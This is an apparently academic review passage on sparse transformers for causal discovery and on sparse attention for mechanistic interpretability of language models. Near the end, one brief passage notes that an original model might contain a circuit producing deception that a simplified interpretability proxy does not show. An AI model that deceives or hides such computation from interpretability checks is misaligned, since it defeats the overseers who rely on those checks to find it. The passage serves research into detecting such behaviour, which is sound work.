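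The thesis tests whether a sparse transformer improves on an ordinary one in accuracy with limited data, consistency across random initialisations, and performance on mazes unlike those in training. The sparse transformer did better on the first two, most clearly when data were scarce.

The size of the mazes helps explain why. With 82 tokens, there are 6,642 possible connections between different tokens, and a forward move needs only two of them, between the agent's cell and the cell in front. In a small dataset, some of the other 6,640 will seem useful by chance. Suppose that whenever the agent was blocked in the training data, a certain distant cell also happened to contain a wall. A dense transformer can use that cell to predict whether the agent will move, and it will then make mistakes in mazes where the cell is empty. A larger dataset would include counterexamples, so a dense model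 could learn to ignore the cell without a sparsity penalty. The advantage of sparsity should therefore shrink as the dataset grows.

The graphs only partly support this account. The ideal graph for a forward move has 84 connections, including each token's connection to itself, but the typical one had about six extra. The graphs in the long tail of Ebersberger's counts had at least 36 extra.

Counting connections is also a weaker test than SHD, because a graph can have the right number of edges in the wrong places. If the agent's cell exchanged information with a distant cell instead of the one in front, the total would still be 84. Minigrid's rules determine exactly which cells interact, so one could compute the SHD. Ebersberger has published the source code, which makes this easier to check than SPARTAN's results in Pong.

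## Fixed masks and gradients as rival methods

Ebersberger and Lei et al. each changed a transformer so that its open connections would form a graph. Time-series researchers want similar graphs, but most of their methods produce a single graph for a whole recording. Some recent work also recovers the graph from an ordinary transformer, without a sparsity penalty.

### Granger causality

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test of whether one time series causes another. Series X Granger-causes series Y if forecasts of Y based on the pasts of all the series, including Y itself, are more accurate than forecasts that leave out X's past.

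The classical version fits two linear regressions. One predicts the target from the past of every series, and the other leaves out the suspected cause. If their errors have variances $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$, the strength of the link is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_U^2}.$$

The index is 0 if leaving the series out does not raise the error variance, and 0.41 if it raises the variance from 1 to 1.5.

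A positive index shows that a series helps prediction, but it doesn't show what an intervention would do. In the earlier example of two boats and an unrecorded gust of wind, the first boat Granger-causes the second without influencing it.

The index also averages over the whole recording. Suppose ball B's past lowers the squared error for ball A from 5 to 1 in the 3% of steps in which they collide, and the error is 1 in all other steps with or without B. The average error is 1.12 without B and 1 with it, so the index is 0.11. With a long recording, the index can reveal this link but not when it was active. Estimating an error variance requires many time steps that follow the same rules, so the classical definition assumes a stationary process, whose statistical properties don't change over time.

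Most neural versions also assume that the graph stays fixed over time. In *Mask2Cause*, Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026) point out that almost all the methods they compare return one graph for all times. They defend this setting with examples such as gene regulation, power networks and industrial processes. One graph may be enough for a fixed network of pipes or genes, but it is close to useless for colliding balls.

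### Attention over time, then over variables

Granger methods still have difficulty with long-range relations, as Poonia, Divo and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs*. Varying delays are also difficult because the classical Granger regression looks back a fixed number of steps. Mahesh, Vashisht and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality*, give the example of a crop that depends on a monsoon arriving at a different time each year.

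The Sparse Attention Transformer takes the last 20 time steps as input. In its first attention layer, each time step is a token that attends to itself and to earlier steps. The model adds up the attention each step receives and keeps the ten steps with the highest totals. In the second layer, each variable is a token made of its ten remaining values, and the variables attend to one another to predict the next step. The model has a top-k limit on time steps but no penalty on edges between variables.

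Mahesh and colleagues get the graph by blocking one variable at a time in the trained network, setting its attention logits to minus infinity. They compute the Granger index from the growth in each target's error and divide all the entries by the largest.

The way the model selects time steps looks flawed. Later steps can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, so earlier steps receive more attention. If every step spread its attention evenly, the oldest would receive a total of 3.6 and the newest 0.05, and the model would keep the ten oldest. Training can't correct this, at least in the algorithm as printed. The second layer receives the selected values but not the weights used to select them, so no gradient from the prediction error reaches the first layer.

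Blocking a variable also differs from Granger's test, which fits a new regression without the suspected cause. If a trained network uses both a ball and its shadow to predict the ball's position, blocking the shadow makes the prediction worse, but a network trained without the shadow might predict as well as one trained with it.

Mahesh and colleagues tested the model on 80 simulated linear datasets of 150 time steps each, with 20 datasets for each of four variable counts. Their baseline was the classical regression with the same window of 20 steps. They report AUC and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

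| Variables | AUC, sparse attention | AUC, regression | F1, sparse attention | F1, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The regression is a weak baseline in this setting. With ten variables and 20 lags, it has 200 coefficients per target, but a dataset of 150 steps gives only 130 examples to fit them. It also did slightly worse than guessing in two of the groups, even though it is designed for linear data like these. A regression with fewer lags, or with a penalty on its coefficients, would be a fairer test.

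### One learned mask for all states

Mask2Cause does charge for edges. It turns the recent history of each variable into one token, so an attention edge between two tokens is a link between two variables. A table of trainable numbers $\Theta$, with one entry per pair, determines how far each edge is open:

$$\hat A=\sigma(\Theta+\gamma I),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{(\hat A_{ij}+\delta)\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m(\hat A_{im}+\delta)\exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt d)}.$$

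The large constant $\gamma$ keeps each variable's edge to itself open, and the tiny constant $\delta$ prevents numerical errors. If ball A has logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the mask entries are 1, 1 and 0.01, the attention weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.001. This mask is the same at every time step and in every layer and head, whereas SPARTAN computes its gates from the current state. The training loss adds a fixed multiple of the average off-diagonal entry of $\hat A$ to the prediction error.

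The formula renormalises the attention weights after masking, so closed tokens don't affect the output through the softmax. Each variable also keeps an open edge to itself, which prevents division by zero.

Muhammad and colleagues also tried multiplying the mask into the weights after the softmax, as SPARTAN does with its gates. Average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.78 on their simulated benchmark, and from 0.82 to 0.74 on series modelled on real recordings, though the second drop is within the spread of the results. Their masks are fractions and SPARTAN's gates are 0 or 1, so SPARTAN's AUC might not fall as much, but the results are some evidence that renormalising helps.

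With fractional masks, the network can also lower the penalty by halving a mask entry and raising the corresponding logit by 0.69, which leaves the attention weights practically unchanged. A low entry therefore doesn't guarantee a weak connection. In one test, the entries for permanent true edges averaged between 0.26 and 0.29 when the model trained on squared error, and about 0.75 when it trained on a different loss. A cut-off of 0.5 would probably delete most true edges in the first case. AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it needs no cut-off.

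Stacking layers also brings back the relay problem, because one variable's history can reach another through a third. Muhammad and colleagues argue that a closed mask entry blocks a source in a one-layer model, but they rely on experiments for deeper models.

The different loss addresses a weakness of squared error, which can miss an edge when one series affects how widely another varies but not its average. For example, a turbulent day on one stock market may make large moves on another more likely the next day, in either direction. Knowing about the first market does not change the best single guess for the second, so keeping the edge does not reduce squared error. Mask2Cause can instead predict both a mean and a variance, and train on the probability they assign to the observed value. In a simulated benchmark where every edge between variables affects only the variance, this version scored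 an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.52 for the squared-error version. RHINO, an earlier method that models changing noise, also scored 1.00. A sparse world model trained on squared error has the same weakness.

On more familiar benchmarks, the method matched or beat most of its rivals:

| Data | AUC, squared error | AUC, mean and variance | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
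| Lorenz-96, 250 steps (forcing 10) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| *E. coli* gene network 2, 21 steps | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Yeast gene network 3, 21 steps | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Lorenz-96 is a chaotic system often used as a toy model of the atmosphere. With ten variables, several methods are close to perfect. With 100 variables, Mask2Cause scored 0.87 to 0.95 and its rivals 0.51 to 0.85, so its advantage is clearer. The gene networks have so few time points that no method does well.

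Muhammad and colleagues also tested a changing true graph by adding an edge that was active only in the second half of a series. The edge's mask entry reached 82% to 95% of the average for permanent edges, so the model returned roughly the union of the two graphs. They call this a safe failure for screening, since it produces extra edges rather than missing ones. On a table of sixteen balls, however, the union is the full global graph.

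In another test, a hidden variable drove four of the ten observed variables. AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.80 on the linear system, where false edges among those four variables scored 10% to 22% higher than other absent edges. On Lorenz-96, the hidden variable had almost no effect.

### The gradients of an ordinary transformer

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, argue that a forecasting transformer already learns the causal graph and that gradients can recover it. Gradients measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

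Their theorem concerns the true distribution of the next value given the past. Variable $j$ at lag $\ell$ is a parent of variable $i$ if and only if

$$H=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\log p(x_{i,t}\mid x_{<t})\right)^{2}\right]>0.$$

If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance $\sigma^2$, $H$ for an input is the average squared gradient of the best forecast with respect to that input, divided by $\sigma^2$. Suppose $x_t=0.8\,y_{t-1}$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.25. The gradient with respect to $y_{t-1}$ is 0.8, so $H=0.64/0.25=2.56$. For every other input, $H$ is 0.

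The proof has two directions. Inputs other than the parents have zero gradients because they add no information about the target once the parents' values are known. A true parent must have a nonzero gradient somewhere, because otherwise the target would be independent of it given the other inputs, which faithfulness rules out.

The theorem's other main assumptions are that effects take at least one time step, the input window covers every true lag, and hidden variables do not create a link between the target and anything but its parents. The inputs must also vary freely enough to have a joint density over a box-shaped region. A shadow that is an exact function of the ball's position breaks this condition because the two cannot vary separately.

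The theorem isn't specific to transformers. Wang and colleagues say that any model that fits the distribution would work, and a convolutional network performed about as well in many of their tests.

With real data, no gradient is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which in their version multiplies each input by a modified gradient. They average the absolute values over many samples and keep the $k$ highest-scoring inputs for each target. As a check, they changed each input by one standard deviation and found that the effect on the forecast correlated strongly with these scores. Raw attention revealed little about the graph in deep transformers but was much more accurate in one-layer models. *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics* reports that attention recovered the connections in simulated networks of neurons at least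 as accurately as the most popular Granger method.

The tests used simulated series of 50,000 to a million steps, with about three parents per variable. On a linear system with ten variables, the transformer reached an F1 score of 0.95, while two established linear methods, DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM, scored 0.95 and 0.98. On nonlinear systems, its average score ranged from 0.40 to 0.73. With 100 variables and nonlinear effects, it scored 0.58, while no other method exceeded 0.18. The transformer is therefore most useful on large nonlinear problems, though its graphs there still contain many errors.

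The choice of $k$ affects these figures. The reported scores for ten variables are consistent with $k=3$, the expected number of parents in the simulator. A user with real data wouldn't know this number.

With ten hidden variables, the F1 score fell to 0.60. Wang and colleagues attribute this to spurious links, but the fixed number of output edges can account for the low score. Recall stayed at 1.00, so every true edge was still among the top three for its target. The reported precision and SHD imply that only about 13 true edges remained among the observed variables. The method had to output 30, so even a perfect ranking would have scored only about 0.61.

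Some series also had several periods, each with its own random graph. With a million steps, the transformer's F1 score was 0.79 for two periods, 0.50 for five and 0.25 for ten. With ten periods its SHD was 43.0, worse than the 27.7 that several baselines scored by returning an empty graph. Still, the gradients seem to distinguish the periods to some extent. With two periods, the transformer's precision was 0.75, while a method that found true edges but could not tell which period they belonged to would have a precision of about 0.5.

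For series based on real recordings, Wang and colleagues changed the method. They used a transformer with one layer and one head, and added a sparsity constraint on its gradients to learn from less data. The benchmark, CausalTime, contains series generated by networks fitted to air-quality, traffic and medical data. Muhammad and colleagues used it too, and the figures for shared baselines such as CUTS+ agree, so we can compare the AUCs directly:

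| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Cause, squared error | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mask2Cause, mean and variance | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Transformer gradients | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Gradients of a small two-layer network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| JRNGC | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| CUTS+ | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

JRNGC, an earlier method, penalises a network's gradients during training. Mask2Cause came first on traffic in Muhammad and colleagues' comparison, which did not include JRNGC. The best score in every column belongs to a method with a sparsity penalty on either a mask or gradients.

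### When training finds the causes by itself

The theorem about gradients does not explain how training would find the right dependencies. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that training does find them in one simple setting. Each position in a sequence of symbols has at most one parent, an earlier position whose symbol determines the probabilities for the child's symbol. The parent–child pairs are the same in every sequence, but these probabilities change from one sequence to the next. To predict the next symbol, a model has to estimate the current sequence's probabilities from its parent–child pairs, so it must identify those pairs.

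Nichani and colleagues show that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer solves this task by storing the graph in the first attention layer. The gradient for each pair of positions measures how much information one symbol carries about the other, and information can only shrink as it passes along a chain. Suppose each symbol is 0 or 1 and copies its parent with a 10% chance of error. A child then matches its parent 90% of the time and its grandparent 82% of the time. The measure used in the proof, a version of mutual information, is 0.64 for the parent and 0.41 for the grandparent. The gradient is therefore larger for the parent, so attention concentrates there without any penalty.

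This works because the most informative earlier token is always the true parent. In the example of two magnets and a gauge that shows their total pull, the gauge is the most informative token, so the same preference would favour the wrong edge. The learned graph is also global, since the parents never change. For positions with several parents, Nichani and colleagues construct a solution that spreads the graph over several heads, and they find in experiments that trained transformers learn it.

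In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) find that when inputs include both causes and spurious cues, training converges to a predictor that relies almost only on the causes if the causal features correlate strongly with one another. The weights for the dominant causal direction grow quickly, and attention then shifts towards the causes and away from their descendants, the variables further down the causal chain. They prove this for a simplified transformer on a minimal causal chain, under a condition on the data, and report the same pattern in experiments on images and text.

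The result gives a reason a dense model might ignore a spurious input, but it depends on that condition. If a ball's motion depends on one weak cause that correlates with nothing else, while the ball's shadow predicts the motion very well, the result does not guarantee that the model will ignore the shadow.

### Local graphs without an attention penalty

Averaging squared gradients over a recording gives a global graph. ELDEN, Hu and colleagues' method, keeps each state's gradients separate, which gives a local graph. It trains a network to predict the next state, computes the partial derivative of each predicted variable with respect to each current one, and draws an edge where the size of the derivative exceeds a threshold. For example, the derivative of a resting ball's next velocity with respect to a moving ball's current velocity is 1 if the moving ball passes on its whole velocity,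 and 0 if the balls are far apart. To use the graphs for exploration, Hu and colleagues train several networks and reward an agent for reaching states where the networks disagree about which edges exist.

A derivative describes only tiny changes around the current state. If an object's next position depends on the square of a control signal, the derivative is zero when the signal is zero, even though any change to the signal would move the object. For a discrete variable, such as a door that is either open or closed, the derivative depends on how the network behaves when the door is slightly open, a state absent from its training data.

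Causal influence detection, the method of Seitzer and colleagues, considers large changes as well, but only to the agent's action. It measures the conditional mutual information between the action $A$ and an object's next state $S'_j$ in the current state $s$:

$$C_j(s)=I(S'_j;A\mid S=s)=\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s'_j\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(s'_j\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. Seitzer and colleagues train a network to predict a distribution over next states and run it with many random actions. They average the predictions to approximate $p(s'_j\mid s)$, then measure how far each prediction is from this average. If half the actions would push a nearby cube to one clearly different place and the other half would leave it in place, $C_j$ is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If the cube is out of reach, every action gives the same prediction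 and $C_j$ is 0.

The methods differ in what they return, what they need and how much work each graph takes once training is over:

| Method | Output | Required inputs | Cost of a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | Local, all pairs of objects | One token per object | Comes with the prediction |
| Sparse Attention Transformer | Global | Named time series | One pass over the data per blocked variable |
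| Mask2Cause | Global | Named time series | None, since the mask is the graph |
| Transformer gradients | Global, with lags | Named time series and a choice of $k$ | One backward pass per predicted number, over many samples |
| ELDEN | Local, all pairs of variables | State variables | One backward pass per predicted number |
| Causal influence detection | Local, from action to objects | State variables and actions | One forward pass per sampled action |

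Hwang and colleagues' codebook lies between the local and global methods, with one graph per region of the state space.

Every method in the table requires the world to be divided into variables beforehand. SPARTAN can use learned object vectors as tokens, although its simulated tests relied on true object masks. ELDEN could in principle also differentiate with respect to such vectors, but it would then have to combine many derivatives into a single score for each pair of objects.

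ELDEN needs more computation as the state grows. For sixteen balls, each with a position and a velocity in two dimensions, the model predicts 64 numbers, so a full graph takes 64 backward passes. Extending causal influence detection to pairs of balls would take more computation, with 1,600 forward passes per step for 100 sampled states per ball, and some samples would put two balls in the same place. SPARTAN avoids these extra passes at test time but takes longer to train.

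### Gradients against penalties

A transformer can learn which inputs matter even with every attention edge open, contrary to one argument for sparsity penalties. On the linear systems, ranking edges by an ordinary transformer's gradients put all the true ones at or near the top. Dense attention shows only that information can flow between tokens, and gradients are a better guide to whether the forecast uses it.

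These results are weaker evidence that penalties are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues themselves say that sparsity helps when data are limited, and they added it for the more realistic benchmark. In Ebersberger's mazes, the penalty also helped most when training data were scarce.

Reading a graph from a model also leaves the model unchanged. In Lei and colleagues' traffic test, deleting irrelevant vehicles disturbed the dense model more than the sparse one. Listing the dense model's largest gradients would not have made its forecasts more stable. Small gradients don't guarantee stability either, because they describe the effect of small changes, and deleting a car is a large change. A closed gate rules out any direct effect through the value it blocks, however large the change, as long as the gate stays closed and the softmax doesn't leak.

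There is little evidence on how well gradients recover local graphs. Wang and colleagues reduce noise by averaging over many samples, but the graph of a single collision has to come from the gradients at one state. Hu and colleagues tested gradients in this local setting and found that ELDEN's derivatives detected edges better than attention weights or a mask trained with a penalty. The mask's poor result shows that a penalty alone is not enough, but the comparison predates SPARTAN, so it did not include SPARTAN's state-dependent random gates. Running SPARTAN in the same environments would test penalties against gradients more directly than any of these studies did.

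## Sparse attention in language models

A causal graph learned from text can't be scored with structural Hamming distance (SHD), precision or recall, because nobody can produce a true graph to compare it with. A simulator can list which billiard ball influences which, but in "The opposite of 'large' is 'small'", the word "large" didn't bring about the word "small" the way one ball moves another. A writer chose both, so the writer's knowledge and intentions are a hidden common cause of every word.

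When tokens are pieces of text, the open gates therefore form only a computation graph. We can still check this graph by intervening on the model, which is much easier than intervening on traffic. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms trained networks have learned, hope that a model with fewer edges will be easier to analyze.

### How many edges are left

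Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) added SPARTAN's gates to two trained language models in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a revision of their 2025 paper. They retrained all the weights of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. For OLMo, they used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and trains a correction to it, built from two much thinner matrices. Each run used a single GPU and took seven days for GPT-2 and fourteen for OLMo.

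| | GPT-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | about 2.25 |
| Loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of text in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Edges per head, if the percentage counts all pairs | 9.0 | 1,153 |
| Edges per head, if it counts only permitted pairs | 4.6 | 578 |
| Edges per token in each head | 0.07–0.14 | 1.1–2.3 |

The last three rows are conversions that depend on which token pairs the percentages cover. In these models, a token can read only from itself and earlier tokens, so only 2,080 of the 4,096 pairs in a 64-token text can have an open edge. Draye and colleagues don't specify which total they used, so the true figures could be those for either total.

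OLMo has twice GPT-2's percentage of open edges and about sixteen times as many open edges per token in each head. It also has 1,024 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2. A single 512-token text in OLMo therefore still has between 590,000 and 1.2 million open edges, far too many to read in a diagram. A 64-token text in GPT-2 has between 660 and 1,300.

Even in GPT-2, combining the layers would probably not give a useful graph. If the lower count is right and the edges are spread evenly over the twelve layers, each token has 0.86 incoming edges per layer. The path matrix would then contain about 1,700 paths into each token, from at most 64 inputs, so most tokens would count as parents of most later ones. To get a readable graph, Draye and colleagues look for the few edges that matter for a particular task.

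The sparse models still work well. The sparse OLMo scored close to the original on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with longer texts, Draye and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B on up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges and found a fact hidden in a long text with 91.9% accuracy, against 91.8% for the dense version. However, the same percentage leaves many more edges per token when the text is longer, and at this length 0.4% amounts to 16 to 33 edges per token in each head.

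The gates also reduced the model's attention to the marker that opens the text. Softmax weights must sum to one, so ordinary language models tend to put attention they don't need on this marker. In the original GPT-2, it receives a large share of the attention through all the later layers. In the sparse version, its share falls to roughly zero from the sixth layer on, because a head can close all its gates and read from no tokens.

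### Addition, where the right answer is known

Draye and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to add two-digit numbers, with and without a penalty on edges. We know which tokens should matter for this task. In 47 + 38, the units digit of the answer depends on the 7 and the 8, and the tens digit depends on the 4, the 3 and the carry.

Both models give correct sums, but only the sparse model's attention pattern resembles the method taught in schools. In its first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits in its own column. In its second layer, a digit attends to the carry only in sums that have one. The dense model spreads its attention over all positions, in a pattern that suggests no particular method.

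Nothing is carried in 42 + 31, so the carry edge is absent from the graph. The tens digit still depends on the units column, because changing the 2 to a 9 would change the sum from 73 to 80. Some part of the model has to distinguish sums that carry from sums that don't, and judging from the published pattern, the gate itself seems to do this, as in the earlier example of the lamp and its switch.

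If all digits are equally common, 45 of the 100 possible pairs in the units column produce a carry, so opening the edge only for those pairs cuts the average penalty by more than half compared with always opening it. Someone who looked only at the graph for 42 + 31, which has no carry, would wrongly conclude that the units digits never affect the tens digit.

Draye and colleagues show only a few sums and don't report how often the pattern holds. Addition is still their clearest example, because readers can compare the edges with a known method.

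### Finding circuits by activation patching

For larger models nobody knows the algorithm in advance, so researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for a particular behaviour. They usually do this with activation patching, in which they run the model on two similar prompts and copy internal activations from one run into the other.

One task uses the prompt "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", which a sensible model should continue with a number from 64 to 99. In the second prompt the first year is 1301, so smaller numbers would also do. To test one attention head, we run the model on the first prompt but replace that head's output with its output on the second. If the model's preference for the right numbers weakens, the head carried information about the year. Let $M$ be this preference, measured as the gap between the model's scores for right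 and wrong continuations. The importance of head $h$ is

$$s_h=M(\text{first prompt})-M(\text{first prompt, with head } h \text{ replaced}).$$

Draye and colleagues rank the heads by this number, keep the top $k$, and freeze the rest at either zero or their average activity. The circuit is the smallest such set that preserves at least 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by 5.0 points, and this preference is 2.1 points with one head left, 3.6 with two and 4.6 with three. The top three heads preserve 92%, so they form the circuit. The same procedure works for individual attention edges.

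In a copying task, where a string of letters repeats and the model has to supply the last one, the sparse GPT-2 needs 9 heads and the original needs 61. Interpretability researchers had already explained how models do this. A head in an early layer passes each token's identity to the next position, and a later one, called an induction head, uses this to find what followed the current letter last time. This pattern is cleaner in the sparse model's nine heads, with each token attending to a single earlier position at a fixed distance.

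Copying gave the largest reduction in heads, with almost seven times fewer in the sparse circuit. In another task, GPT-2 completed sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to", where the answer is John. OLMo completed longer sentences of this type, and also filled in the name of an argument in the documentation of a computer function. Across these tasks and the one about years, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

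Circuits in the sparse GPT-2 have fewer edges partly because the whole model has about 450 times fewer open edges than the original. The number of heads is a better test because the penalty doesn't count heads, though it does leave some of them almost inactive.

The ranking may also put dense models at a disadvantage. Suppose two heads both copy the right letter and either would be enough. Replacing one changes nothing, so both rank low, and the circuit has to include many heads that are less useful before it includes either of these. If the original GPT-2 has more such duplication, some of the 61 heads in its circuit are there because of the ranking and aren't needed for copying.

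Keeping 90% of the preference shows that a circuit is nearly sufficient for the behaviour. Showing that it is also necessary would require disabling its heads and leaving the others intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at the same time.

### Attribution graphs

A list of attention heads shows where information moves but not what it is about. An attribution graph also shows what that information is about, because its nodes are features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to something recognisable, such as words about size.

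Researchers obtain features by training a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the small neural networks between the attention layers and rebuilds their output from a few features at a time. Draye and colleagues trained transcoders for both versions of GPT-2, with 24,576 features per layer, but not for OLMo because it would have taken too much computation.

The strength of the edge from one feature to another is

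$$a=f^\top J\,g,$$

where $f$ is the vector that the first feature writes and $g$ the vector that determines how strongly the second one responds. The matrix $J$ describes how a change at the first feature's position reaches the second, with the attention weights and all other nonlinear steps held at their values for the current prompt. Holding them fixed makes the effect a plain sum over routes through the network. We can then block one head, compute $a$ again and see how much is missing. If $a$ falls from 1.0 to 0.4, that head carries 60% of the edge.

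Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs (each is one attention edge in one head) and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge. Analyzing a graph also took minutes instead of hours because closed edges can be skipped.

The worked example is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". After pruning, its graph has 82 features, most of them in four groups: opposition and comparison, size, words in quotation marks, and the answer "small". In the sparse model, five attention edges in five heads carry 80% of the size features' influence on the answer. All five run directly from the token "large" to the last token. In the original model, carrying the same share takes more than forty heads.

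Draye and colleagues then examine why these edges are open. The query at the last token comes mostly from features for quoted words, and the key at "large" comes from the features for size and opposition together. So the heads attend to a quoted word that earlier layers have marked as the one to reverse. Their value matrices then turn "large" into something close to "small". This analysis goes further than the usual attribution graph, which takes the attention weights as given.

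The account depends on human labels, and some of them are loose. One feature in the opposition group responds to the word "wider" in every example listed for it. The account also depends on the transcoder, which only approximates the network it replaces. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a toy model with a known circuit and found that they can replace a calculation with several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the model's behaviour. Such a shortcut would look just like the five parallel heads that lead straight from "large" to "small". The heads are part of the model itself, but the transcoder could be omitting steps between the two words.

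### Sparse weights instead of sparse attention

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI make weights sparse rather than attention. They train models on Python code and, after each step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is left. Weights are the same for every input, so the result is one fixed wiring diagram of neurons, whereas attention gates give each text its own graph of tokens. On simple tasks, the circuits have about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has nine connections and gives much finer detail than a list of attention heads. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial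 share of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, far more than in a dense model. The drawback is that weight-sparse models must be trained from scratch and need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, whereas making OLMo's attention sparse took two weeks on one GPU.

### From the circuit back to the original model

A small circuit can misrepresent even the sparse model it comes from. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work of Gao and colleagues on simple English sentences and mostly confirmed that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

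In another test, the model had to finish sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori pruned the model using only sentences that named one man and one woman. When both names had the same gender, the full model was also right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability. They presumably chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, a rule the full model can't have been relying on.

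Drori's criticism applies less directly to the circuits in GPT-2 and OLMo. The pruning method searches for any combination of nodes that gives a low error, so it can find one that does so by accident. Draye and colleagues rank each head by its own effect, which makes such accidents less likely. However, they try freezing the other heads both at zero and at their average, and report whichever gives the smaller circuit. Drori also chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones.

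A correct account of the sparse model may be wrong about the original dense model. Training matched the two models' outputs, but networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. Draye and colleagues write that their goal "is not to preserve the computational circuit" of the dense model, and that they expect training to reorganise it.

Their own measurements for GPT-2 support the caution. On the tasks about names and years, the most important heads in the sparse and original models overlapped by 40% to 50%. They don't report how many heads they compared, which affects how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random sets of 14 heads out of 144 would overlap by about 10% on average, and two random sets of 60 by about 42%. For individual edges, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for heads paired at random. The sparse model has kept some of the original's structure,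 but most of its edges don't match GPT-2's.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Draye co-authored, takes the results to suggest more broadly that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. The same problem affects this conclusion. The sparse model's good predictions don't establish it, because training also changed the rest of the network, which could have taken over the work of the missing edges. The experiment does establish that a model can predict about as well without those edges.

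Using an explanation to predict how the dense model will fail is a better test of whether the explanation carries over. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse model measures bracket nesting depth by averaging a signal over the whole context. A long list should dilute the signal, and the sparse model did make mistakes on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability did too, which is encouraging, though they might struggle with long lists for other reasons.

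Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. When they changed the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. So the dense model has a counterpart to that one variable, although the rest of its circuit could be different. They call these results preliminary.

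The review calls the general difficulty the "proxy fidelity problem" and explains that it matters for safety because the original model may contain a circuit that produces deception even if researchers find none in the simplified one. The review discusses the problem mainly for transcoders and similar tools, but it applies equally to a retrained sparse model. As one remedy, the review proposes swapping internal activity between inputs in both models, checking that their outputs change in the same way, and training the simplified model to pass this test.

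The paper describes sparse attention as making attention patterns interpretable, and lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation. It also states that no current method of this type makes a model's computation completely or immediately understandable.

If people use the sparse model in place of the original, any circuit found in it describes the model they are running, and whether the circuit transfers to the original no longer matters. OLMo's benchmark scores suggest that this is feasible at seven billion parameters. Draye and colleagues leave open how much performance larger models would lose, especially on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.
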